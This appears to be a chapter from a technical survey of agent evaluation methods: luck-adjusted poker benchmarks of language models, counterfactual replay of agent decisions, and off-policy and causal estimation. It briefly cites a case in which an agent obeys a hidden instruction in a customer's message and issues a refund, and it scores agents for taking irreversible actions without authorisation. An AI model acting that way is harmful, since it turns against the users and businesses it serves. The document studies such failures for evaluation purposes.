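2. For each deal of the cards, add the estimated value before the deal and subtract the estimated value after it. This is the correction from the 80% hand.
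3. Do the same for each choice by the reference player. Good poker players randomise, so the agent can be lucky in which action it faces. Suppose the reference player folds 40% of the time, which is worth 50 to the agent, and calls 60% of the time, which is worth −10. The average is 14. If it folds, the correction is 14 − 50 = −36.
4. Add the corrections to the averaged result from the first step.

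The corrections in the second and third steps average to zero for any fixed value estimates, for the reason the table shows. The first step replaces one result with a correctly weighted average, so it doesn't change the expected score either. AIVAT is therefore unbiased, and an agent cannot gain by adapting its play to the scoring method.

Burch and colleagues tested their luck-correction method, AIVAT, on a million poker hands. Their value estimates were crude because they came from a simplified game that could not distinguish most card situations. Even so, the standard deviation per hand fell from 26.0 to 8.1 chips. The number of hands needed for a given precision depends on the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands are enough. In a small practice game where the value estimates were almost exact, the standard deviation fell from 3.5 to 0.006.

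Some luck remains because the evaluator doesn't know the agent's strategy and so can't correct for the agent's random choices. AIVAT also scores the agent's whole strategy against one opponent, without identifying which decisions were wrong. For example, a bet worth +60 is still a mistake if another action was worth +80.

### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to test language models against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools. The paper's headline results mix margins of one and two standard errors, so the margins here are 95% intervals based on its detailed figures. All scores are in big blinds per 100 hands.

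| Agent | Raw score | Luck-adjusted score | Cost of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 ± 6.0 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 ± 7.3 | $1,915 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | $323 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 ± 4.5 | $72 |
| Folding every hand | −63.1 | −64.6 ± 3.4 | n/a |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | $403 |

After adjusting for luck, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both lost to a superhuman player, though they appeared to have won by a wide margin on raw scores. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 is far larger than the uncertainty, but the first three models are too close to rank.

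Adjusting scores for luck matters because playing more hands is slow and expensive. Testing GPT-5.4 took 636 hours of running time, and ten times as many hands would have cost about $19,000.

Provost and colleagues also read the models' explanations. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 mistook cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse, and the error usually lasted for the whole hand. Better strategy would not fix this mistaken belief. The researchers think such errors explain some but not all of the gap.

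GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, supplies the test, the reference player and the luck adjustment. As evidence that the player is strong, the company cites a win of 19.4 ± 4.1 over Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, in 150,000 hands. The player is proprietary, so outside researchers can use the scores but cannot recalculate the adjustment.

### PokerSkill and newer models

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested two newer models on the same benchmark. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 scored −13.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −17.0. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3 is small enough to be due to chance.

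They then added a program that classifies the situation, gives the model advice written by poker experts for that situation, and limits it to a few reasonable actions. The scores improved to −5.7 for GPT-5.5, −8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −8.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. The program alone scored −13.2, as did GPT-5.5 alone, so the two did better together. However, without a model, the program always took the first action on its list, so its score may understate what the expert rules could do alone.

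The paper describes its error margins as one standard error in one place and as 95% intervals in another. This matters for Claude Opus 4.7, whose score with the rules has a margin of 6.4. If that margin is one standard error, the model's improvement of 8.3 could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues also state that AIVAT reduces variance about thirtyfold on this benchmark, which would make a score from 5,000 hands as precise as a raw score from 150,000. They do not show how they got this figure, and Provost and colleagues claim only a tenfold saving. The published scores allow a rough check, since the gap between a model's raw and adjusted scores is the luck that AIVAT removed. Comparing these gaps with the remaining standard errors suggests that AIVAT reduced variance about 29-fold for the nine best language models and 8-fold for the other six. With so few models, either number could be wrong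 by half or more. Still, a larger reduction for the best models would make sense, because value estimates based on near-perfect play should fit strong players better than weak ones.

### Value estimates chosen after the game

AIVAT's guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the value estimates before seeing the hands. For the player who lost 100, the evaluator could instead pick estimates of 200 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. Their probability-weighted average is −40, so the correction is −40 + 1,000 = 960 and the adjusted result is +860. A win would have been adjusted to −140, so the long-run average would still be 60 if these estimates were fixed in advance. But an evaluator who already knows that the player lost can choose estimates that make this hand look as good as they like.

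Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this with 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played against human professionals. When they fitted the value estimates to make the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. When they instead fitted the estimates to a chosen conclusion, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that each player had won and also that each had lost.

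The original Pluribus analysis did not have this flaw. Pluribus's raw score was −7.0, but its AIVAT-adjusted score was +4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Because a legitimate adjustment can turn a loss into a win, readers need to know that the evaluator fixed the estimates in advance.

Estimates fixed in advance can still be poor. When Kim and Sandholm trained one set of estimates on a small sample of other hands, adjusting scores with them raised the standard error from 8.8 to 9.9. They reduced it to 7.5 by giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates. With this weighting, the same precision takes 43% fewer hands than when all hands are weighted equally, but only about 27% fewer than with no adjustment. The weighting can also introduce bias if it is related to the results, though they estimated the bias at only 0.3.

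### Errors that an equilibrium player does not punish

An agent can score well against an equilibrium player and still be easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. An agent that always plays rock wins, loses and draws equally often against an equilibrium player, so it breaks even on average. But an opponent who notices the pattern will play paper and win every round.

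Exploitability measures this weakness. It is how much a strategy would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it, measured from the game's equilibrium value:

exploitability = equilibrium value − result against the best possible opponent

If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1. If an agent instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. Both agents average 0 against the equilibrium player.

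Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of poker error. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking a sometimes-correct action too often or too rarely. When an equilibrium strategy mixes two actions, both have the same expected value against an equilibrium opponent, so choosing them in the wrong proportions loses no money against that opponent. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes.

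The models seem to make frequency mistakes. When its opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others. An observant opponent could fold all but strong hands to the second raise, and rule out the best hands whenever GPT-5.3 just called. Provost and colleagues suspect that this makes the models highly exploitable, but they did not measure it.

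The benchmark score gives a minimum for an agent's exploitability. The players alternate positions, so the equilibrium value is zero, and the best possible opponent would win at least as much as GTO Wizard AI does. GPT-5.3's exploitability is therefore at least about 16 big blinds per 100 hands, but it could be far higher. For the agent that folds every hand, exploitability can be calculated exactly. An opponent that raises every hand would alternately win half a big blind and a whole one, which comes to 75 big blinds per 100 hands. The folding agent lost 64.6 per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI.

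An exact figure for a language model would require its action probabilities in every situation, which is infeasible in a game this large. A practical alternative is to let an opponent study the model and adapt, although a weak opponent might miss the model's flaws. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Game Arena, where models play heads-up poker against each other. This can reward a model for adapting, but each score depends on which other models play.

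Low exploitability is not always the right goal. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy averages 0 per round against an opponent that always plays paper, while an agent that notices the pattern and switches to scissors earns 1 per round.

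## Replaying a decision with a different action

Many agent benchmarks run entirely in software, so evaluators can return to a decision point, make the agent take a different action and see how the run ends. A run restarted in this way is called a counterfactual rollout. These rollouts are useful because most tasks, such as handling a refund or repairing software, have no equivalent of a chess engine, which can reliably score a move without playing out the game.

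### The procedure

To compare the actions available at one decision point, an evaluator:

1. saves the environment and the agent's conversation just before the decision;
2. restores a separate copy for each available action and forces that action once;
3. lets a fixed policy, usually the agent's own, finish each run;
4. grades every run for success, cost and serious errors;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 and averages the results for each action.

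The policy that finishes the runs is called the continuation policy. The average result for each action estimates its action value Q, and the evaluator can calculate regret from these estimates. Suppose an agent issued a refund immediately. In ten replays of each option, the run succeeds 5 times when the agent issues the refund, 7 times when it asks the customer a question and 8 times when it checks the order. If we ignore cost, the refund has an estimated regret of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

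The evaluator should replay the original action too, because a failed run may succeed on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens, using 62 failed runs in a simulated back office of an online shop. When they restored a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They therefore score a correction as its success rate minus the success rate of the repeated original action, with five continuations of each.

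In one of these runs, the agent sent a customer an email at step 43 that failed the final check. Most of the models diagnosing the failure rewrote the email. In the best cases, all five continuations from the rewritten email succeeded, compared with one in five from the original, so the rewrite had an effect of 80 percentage points. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed. Repeating the original refund led to success three times in five, probably because restarting one step earlier gave the agent a chance to write a better email. The changed refund therefore had an effect of −60 points. An evaluator who replayed only the changed refund would have missed this effect.

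### What to restore

Under the test in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an environment is suitable for replay if any fixed sequence of actions produces the same distribution of results from the restored copy as from the original point.

To replay a decision, an evaluator often has to restore running programs as well as files. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), some agent frameworks undo changes to files but leave running programs as they were, so the two no longer match. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an agent that uses a Python program to try out database designs. Restoring only the database leaves the program with outdated information about it, while copying only the program lets changes one branch makes to the database appear in the others.

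*Planarian* (2026) points out that remote services need separate copies as well. Its rollback method deliberately lets the agent remember its failed attempts. This helps an agent explore its options, but it would spoil an evaluation because the agent would complete the second branch knowing how the first one ended.

Canale and Soulis check their restorations by rerunning every recorded action and confirming that each observation matches the original exactly. This is possible because their environment has no randomness. The physics simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a fixed random seed to make its runs repeatable.

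When chance does affect the outcome, evaluators can give both branches the same random events to reduce noise. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. If the branches are independent, the difference between their results has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and the 0.1 gap equals two standard errors only after 196 pairs of replays. Suppose instead that shared events make both actions succeed or fail together, except in the 10% of cases where only A succeeds. The variance then falls to 0.09, and 36 pairs are enough.

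The original run and the replay can easily share a simulated tool failure, but sharing the randomness in a language model's choice of words is harder, because the same random numbers can lead to different words once the two conversations differ.

### Ask, search, act or commit

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, replayed 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a benchmark where an agent talks with a user and operates tools that change a simulated environment. They used the results to train SURE-Act, a program that chooses an agent's next kind of action. There are four kinds: ask the user, search without changing anything, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. At each point, the researchers forced every available kind for one turn, while the agent still wrote the question or tool call itself. This produced 3,115 outcomes, each scored as

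utility = success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical error

Success and critical error are each 0 or 1, and both weights, λ and η, were 1. A critical error means that the environment accepted an irreversible action without the required authorisation. A successful run with a cost of 0.3 scores 0.7 without a critical error and −0.3 with one. The second score is worse than the −0.2 for a failed run with a cost of 0.2 and no critical error.

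The researchers compared several simple rules with the best single kind of action, which they picked in hindsight for each test set:

| Rule | Difference in average utility |
|---|---|
| Choose the best recorded action every time | +0.111 |
| Always search | −0.007 |
| Always make a reversible change | −0.039 |
| Choose at random | −0.063 |
| Always ask the user | −0.165 |
| Always make an irreversible change | −0.210 |

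Searching was a good default, but asking every time was nearly as bad as always committing. These results come from two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with one simulated user and one set of prices, so they don't show that agents generally ask too much.

At 12.6% of the decision points, the choice of action made no difference. At 47.2%, the best recorded action differed from the one the best single rule would pick, so the whole possible gain of 0.111 comes from about half of the decisions. An evaluator who weighted every step equally would spend much of the effort on choices that hardly matter.

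Critical errors occurred in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs for all four kinds of action. The rate was highest after a forced search. A search can't commit anything by itself, so the agent must have made those errors later in the run.

Agents may also be poor judges of their own options. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool an agent preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative at 49% of the decision points examined. If each comparison involved two tools, choosing at random would have done about as well.

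Liu, Jiao and colleagues also report a failed experiment that shows why branches need to run to their natural end. On a second benchmark, they stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns. The benchmark's grader gave a score of zero to any conversation that ended early, and only handing the customer over to someone else ended the conversation properly. A program trained on these scores chose the handover at all 6,771 decisions.

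### One replay can favour the worse action

The SURE-Act data contain only one replay of each action. When the researchers repeated the procedure, the best action changed across three rounds at 345 of 725 decision points, even though they had set the models' sampling randomness to zero. Some of these changes were probably between nearly equal actions. The best single rule was the same in all three rounds, so the averages were much more reliable than the results for individual decisions.

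Even a perfectly graded replay can point the wrong way. Suppose action A scores 0.1 more than action B in nine runs out of ten, but 2 less in the tenth, perhaps because it sometimes deletes a customer's data. On average, A's advantage is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.11

B is therefore better by 0.11, but a single replay of each favours A 90% of the time. More replays help only slowly:

| Replays of each action | Chance that A has the higher average |
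|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 2% |

An evaluator who counts wins instead of averaging scores will never correct the mistake, because A wins nine times out of ten. Liu, Jiao and colleagues prove that the method they used to train SURE-Act can also learn to prefer the action that wins more often over the one with the higher average score. This matters most for rare, serious errors, which are often the reason for examining an agent's decisions.

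Too few replays also make regret look larger than it is. Suppose four actions each succeed half the time, so the choice doesn't matter and regret is zero. If the evaluator replays each action once, at least one succeeds 94% of the time. Treating the best result as the best action's true value then gives an average estimated regret of 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. The possible gain of 0.111 in the SURE-Act data is probably too high for the same reason.

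A control experiment shows roughly how large this effect is. For each task, the researchers picked the best of four ordinary reruns in hindsight, which raised the score by 0.060 through luck alone. Picking the best of four forced first actions raised it by 0.150, so the first action did matter, but luck can produce a sizeable apparent gain. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the best action with one set of replays and measuring its value with a fresh set.

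### Who finishes the run

An action can look bad because the agent can't follow it up. Suppose a coding agent can either patch a fault or rewrite the faulty module, and the evaluator tries two continuation policies:

| Continuation policy | Success after patch | Success after rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 50% | 20% |
| A stronger agent | 60% | 90% |

Choosing the rewrite has a regret of 0.3 if the agent has to finish the job itself, but choosing the patch has a regret of 0.3 if the stronger agent takes over. Both results are correct. Finishing the runs with the agent's own policy shows what this agent should have done given its abilities, while using a stronger policy shows whether the option was promising. If an evaluator reports that the rewrite was a mistake, a developer needs to know which policy finished the runs, because the remedy might be to improve the agent's rewriting.

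Canale and Soulis found a case where this dependence probably mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw a complete failed run and could change one action, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live without knowing whether they would fail. In its live interventions, 81% of the actions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41–48% for the other four supervisors. Sol also tended to intervene earlier. After an early reading, the agent still has to make the later decision itself and can repeat its mistake.

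A value measured by replay also applies only to changing a single decision. SURE-Act learned from runs in which the original agent resumed control after one forced turn. With constant overrides, the original agent no longer controls the rest of the run, so the run differs from those in the training data. When SURE-Act overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, the overall score on ToolSandbox fell by 0.071. When a stopping rule reduced overrides to 23% of decision points, the score rose by 0.034.

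### Blaming one step for a failure

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, made the largest of these comparisons. They took 1,864 trajectories from two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three benchmarks: AppWorld (simulated apps), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (online shopping). After every step except the last, they tried four kinds of correction:

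- the agent reflects on its progress;
- a critic checks the work and suggests a next action;
- a stronger model chooses the next action;
- an adviser gives guidance based on the agent's past failures.

The agent then finished the run. The resulting "stepwise outcome table" covers about 82,000 continuations, roughly 44 per trajectory, and records how much each correction changed the final score.

The researchers then tested whether an agent's uncertainty shows when and where to correct it. They calculated 14 measures at each step, mostly from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. On AppWorld, a combination of these measures detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. AUROC measures how well a score separates failing runs from successful ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

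The same measures were barely useful for choosing where to intervene. Within each failed run, the researchers ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much a correction helped. For the past-failures guidance, the median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15 with the best measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Measures that were good at detecting failing runs were not generally good at finding the step where a correction would help.

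Corrections also harmed runs that would otherwise have succeeded. On AppWorld, correcting a successful run at a random step lowered its score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of correction. Qwen completed 65.5% of its tasks unaided, so the most harmful kind of correction would have to make 61% of the failing runs succeed to offset the loss. Part of the measured harm is probably ordinary variation between runs, since a repeat of a successful run can only do as well or worse.

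Some of the apparent benefit also comes from running the task again. A monitor trained on the table raised Gemma's success on ALFWorld from 74.5% to 85.2%, a gain of 10.7 points. Restarting at the same steps without a message accounted for 5.7 of those points, leaving a gain of 5.0.

These results suggest that the step where a run went wrong is not necessarily the best one to fix. In runs that a correction could rescue, a judge usually placed the first error in the last third, but the most helpful corrections came in the middle. Correcting a step the judge had marked as wrong helped less than correcting one marked as right.

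One reason a replay can't settle by itself which step was to blame is that changing any one of several steps can prevent the same failure. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the document could rescue the run, and so could replacing the refund. Replay would credit both changes, although the mistake began at step 5. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent obeys a hidden instruction in a customer's message and then issues a refund. Replacing the refund call would have prevented the loss, but blaming that call is misleading because it only carries out the earlier decision.

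Replaying one step at a time can also miss wrong actions. Suppose an agent puts the wrong figures in a report and sends it to the wrong person. Fixing either mistake alone still leaves a failed task, so neither replay shows an effect. This may explain some of the five failures in *ReplayRCA* that none of the 13 models could repair with a single action.

A run can also become unrecoverable well before its final step. In the pilot study in *Choosing Before Acting*, 95% of failed runs remained unrecoverable after going back one step, and 76% after going back four. The final step is therefore a poor default guess for where a run went wrong. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the final step, its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

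### Replaying only some decisions

Replaying every decision with every available action takes a lot of computation. For an agent that makes 31 decisions with four available actions each, replaying each action five times takes 620 continuations. If these are half as long as a full run on average, they take as much computation as 310 full runs. Li, Wang and colleagues used replay to train a coding agent, trying one alternative action at no more than four steps per run. This still raised the computing time from 188 to 321 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

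They chose steps where the agent was uncertain, favoring actions that change the environment, such as file edits. This is a reasonable way to search for important decisions, but the stepwise outcome table suggests that selecting steps by uncertainty will miss many of them. An evaluator also cannot treat the average effect at these steps as the average for the whole run.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, solve the second problem by choosing steps at random with known probabilities. Their method, calibrated counterfactual replay, first predicts how much better each action was than a typical alternative. It then replays some of the decisions to correct the predictions:

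estimate = d + (S/q) × (D − d)

Here d is the prediction, q is the probability of replaying this decision, S is 1 if the replay takes place and 0 if not, and D is the difference measured in the replay. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the true difference is 0.5 and q is 0.25. A noiseless replay gives an estimate of 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.4, and without a replay the estimate stays at 0.2. The average is 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.5, which equals the true difference even though the prediction was wrong.

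Individual estimates can be far off, as the 1.4 shows. Their variance is

variance = σ²/q + (1/q − 1) × (d − Δ)²

where σ² is the variance of the replay results and Δ is the true difference. Better predictions shrink the second term but not the first, so they can't replace replays altogether. The method also requires the evaluator to fix the predictions before seeing the replays, and to choose the alternative action without looking at what the agent did. Otherwise, an evaluator could make almost any decision look good by comparing it with a poor alternative.

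Meng and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 decision points where they could calculate the true difference exactly. The root-mean-square error fell from 0.116 with predictions alone to 0.067 with selective replay. Their rule is more likely to select decisions where the prediction is uncertain, the replay takes little compute and the result would affect training most. Replaying every decision with equal probability gave a slightly smaller error of 0.065. Their rule improved the training signal, but an evaluator who only wants accurate estimates may do just as well with equal probabilities.

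### Actions that cannot be rerun

An evaluator cannot replay a decision in the real world if the original action cannot be undone. Examples include emailing a customer, asking a person a question, making a trade that moves a market price, and breaking an object with a robot. The evaluator can simulate these situations instead, but the results then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the recorded run to predict the outcome of the action not taken. Suppose a delivery agent took the motorway and was delayed by a storm. The model would use the record of that journey to predict how long the other road would have taken in the same storm. This separates the effect of the route from that of the weather, and it can be easier than predicting a whole new journey, including its weather. But nobody can rerun the day to check whether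 the model misjudged how the storm affected the other road. When past runs include different choices in similar situations, evaluators can also use those logs to estimate the value of an action the agent didn't take.

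## Estimating untried actions from logs and causal models

Suppose a customer-service agent has handled 1,000 real cases and escalated some of them to a human specialist. Its developer wants to know how well a policy of always escalating would have done. The developer can't replay the cases, but the log includes the results of those that were escalated. Off-policy evaluation uses data logged under one policy to estimate how well another would do.

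### Reweighting the log

Write old(a|x) and new(a|x) for the probabilities that the logged policy and the new policy take action a in situation x, and r(x, a) for the average reward. The new policy's average reward in situation x is

sum over a of new(a|x) × r(x, a) = sum over a of old(a|x) × [new(a|x)/old(a|x)] × r(x, a)

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's actions, which are the ones in the log. An evaluator can therefore multiply each logged reward by a weight and take the average:

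estimate = average of w × reward, where w = new(a|x)/old(a|x)

Suppose the agent escalated 100 of the 1,000 cases at random, and 60 of those went well. To evaluate a policy that always escalates, importance weighting gives each escalated case a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and every other case a weight of 0. The estimated success rate is 10 × 60/1,000 = 0.6. If the agent had escalated only 10 cases, each would have a weight of 100, and a single success would move the estimate by 0.1. The standard error would rise from about 0.05 to about 0.15.

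Here the estimate is just the success rate of the escalated cases. The weights become useful when the agent escalates some kinds of case more often than others. Suppose half the cases are hard and half are easy:

| Cases | Chance of escalation | Escalated | Went well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hard | 0.16 | 80 | 40 |
| 500 easy | 0.04 | 20 | 18 |

The raw success rate of the escalated cases is 58%, but always escalating would succeed in 50% of the hard cases and 90% of the easy ones, or 70% overall. Weighting each success by the inverse of its probability of escalation gives the correct rate, (40/0.16 + 18/0.04)/1,000 = 0.70.

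The method needs three conditions:

- The evaluator knows the probability with which the old policy took each logged action.
- The policies overlap, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. An agent that always takes its favourite action fails this condition.
- No hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

The last condition matters most when the evaluator has to reconstruct the probabilities. An evaluator who can't tell from the log which cases were hard might assume a probability of 0.1 throughout and get an estimate of 0.58. If the agent recorded its true probabilities of 0.16 and 0.04, the estimate is right even if the evaluator doesn't know why they differ.

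### Correcting a model with the log

Another approach is to fit a model that predicts the reward of each action and average its predictions for the new policy. This is less noisy, but any systematic error in the model goes straight into the result. The doubly robust estimator uses importance weighting to estimate that error and remove it:

estimate = average of [predicted reward under the new policy + w × (actual reward − predicted reward of the logged action)]

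Suppose a crude model predicts that every escalation succeeds with probability 0.8. Among the hard cases, the 40 successes beat the prediction by 0.2 each and the 40 failures fall short by 0.8 each, a total error of −24. Among the easy cases the total is +2. The weighted correction is (−24/0.16 + 2/0.04)/1,000 = −0.10, which brings the estimate from 0.80 to 0.70. The name comes from what happens when one ingredient is wrong:

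| | Correct probabilities | 0.1 assumed for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward model | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model that always predicts 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Statisticians were already using this idea when *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to policies. In practice both ingredients are usually somewhat wrong, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) analyzes how their errors affect the estimate's bias and variance. The replay method of Meng and colleagues has the same form, but its evaluator has the advantage of setting the selection probabilities and so knows them exactly.

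### Why long runs break the weights

Over a run of several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = [new(a₁)/old(a₁)] × [new(a₂)/old(a₂)] × … × [new(a_T)/old(a_T)]

Suppose a run has 31 steps, and at each one the logged agent had an 80% chance of taking the action the new policy would take. Only 0.8³¹, or about 0.1%, of logged runs follow the new policy all the way, and each of those has a weight of about 1,000. A log of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such run. Errors in the recorded probabilities also multiply across steps. If each probability is 5% too low, the final weight is 4.9 times too large.

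*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) measured the problem on four agent benchmarks, where the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Liu, Xiong and colleagues made five versions of each agent by replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, then tried to rank the versions using only another agent's logs. Importance weighting had an average rank correlation of −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one, although both methods had access to the logged agent's probabilities.

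Their alternative is to train a simulator, called a world model, on the logs and run the new agent in it. Its average correlation was 0.82. This is promising, but telling a competent agent from a partly random one is an easy test, and most of the correlations were calculated from only five versions. On one benchmark, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. A correct ranking also doesn't mean the estimated success rates are accurate.

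A single long answer causes the same trouble because a language model builds it from many tokens. *OTROPE* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole answer can become vanishingly small. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to compare five language-model policies on 4,961 user prompts by reweighting logged answers. A common warning sign for such estimates is a low effective sample size:

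effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

In the example with hard and easy cases, the effective sample size is 64, although the log contains 100 escalations. Landesberg and Narayan used a method that evens out extreme weights, which raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%. The estimates still put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19–49% of the logged answers resembled the new policy's typical answers, and evening out the weights can't supply the answers missing from the log.

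Generating fresh answers and scoring them with a calibrated LLM judge ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. Adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimator gave 94.1%, so the log didn't improve the ranking. Fresh answers are easy to generate when the output is only text, but an agent that sends refunds can't try out actions as freely. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting logged data may still work for short outputs, small changes to a policy and choices among a few tools. The decision to escalate fits that description if the evaluator is assessing only that decision rather than a whole run.

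### What would have happened in this case?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would do on average. A customer whose case went badly may instead ask whether escalating that particular case would have helped. Answering this requires keeping everything else about the case the same, including chance events.

A structural causal model makes this question precise. It treats each variable as a fixed function of its direct causes and some hidden noise:

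outcome = f(situation, action, noise)

Suppose the noise u is a random number between 0 and 1. An escalated case goes well if u is at most 0.6, and any other case goes well if u is at most 0.4. The agent did not escalate this case, and it went badly. The evaluator then takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise. The case went badly without escalation, so u must be above 0.4.
2. Change the action. With escalation, the threshold is 0.6.
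3. Predict the outcome. Values from 0.4 to 0.6 make up a third of the remaining range, so escalation would have succeeded with probability 0.33.

Escalation succeeds 60% of the time on average, but the failure is evidence that this case was harder than most. Replaying the decision with fresh randomness would ignore that evidence.

### When the data cannot answer

The 0.33 depends on the function f, and other functions fit the same data. Suppose escalated cases instead succeed when u is above 0.4. They still succeed 60% of the time, but now every case that fails without escalation would have succeeded with it, so the answer is 1.

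The problem is clearest when half of cases succeed under either action. Here are two possibilities for 100 cases:

| Cases that succeed | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent does | 50 | 0 |
| Only if escalated | 0 | 50 |
| Only if not escalated | 0 | 50 |
| Never | 50 | 0 |

A randomised trial would find a 50% success rate for both actions in either column. But a case that failed after escalation would also have failed without it in the first column, whereas it would have succeeded in the second. Average success rates cannot distinguish the two columns, however much data is collected, a problem called non-identifiability.

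An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by assuming, for example, that if escalation helps on average, it never harms an individual case. This assumption, called monotonicity, is also untestable. Better records also leave little uncertainty if they can be used to predict almost perfectly which cases will succeed under one of the actions. In software, the evaluator may be able to rerun a case with the other action and the same random seed.

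An evaluator can still judge the decision by what the agent knew. If both actions succeed half the time and nothing distinguishes the cases beforehand, either choice has zero regret. Whether the other action would have succeeded in a particular case matters for assigning blame, deciding compensation and finding out why a policy fails.

### The Gumbel-max model

Monotonicity applies to two actions and two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, extended the idea to any number of outcomes. Their model gives each possible outcome j its own noise gⱼ, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the highest value of

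log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the outcome's probability under the chosen action. This selects each outcome with exactly the right probability. To find a counterfactual, the evaluator draws noise values consistent with the observed outcome, replaces the probabilities with those for the other action, and sees which outcome now has the highest value.

Suppose the possible results of a case are as follows:

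| Result | Probability under action A | Probability under action B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Refund | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Complaint | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the agent took A and solved the problem, the model implies that B would have solved it too, because B raises the probability of that result by a larger factor than that of any other. If A led to a complaint, B would still have done so with probability 0.50, solved the problem with probability 0.36, and led to a refund with probability 0.14.

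In general, the result can change only to one whose probability rose by a larger factor (or fell by a smaller one) than the observed result's did. Oberst and Sontag call this counterfactual stability. The assumption is reasonable, but they stress that data cannot confirm it, because other mechanisms produce exactly the same probabilities.

The researchers used the model to debug a sepsis treatment policy in a simulation. The log contained 1,000 patients whose physicians could see every variable, including diabetes and blood glucose, but the researchers removed those two before training a new policy. The new policy scored higher than the physicians' under importance weighting, although it was worse. Averaging the counterfactuals overestimated it just as much, because the model that generated them also lacked the two variables.

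The individual counterfactuals were more useful. About 10% of patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have been discharged under the new policy. In one such case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor checking the chart could spot the mistake, even though the model behind the prediction was wrong.

### Counterfactuals for language agents

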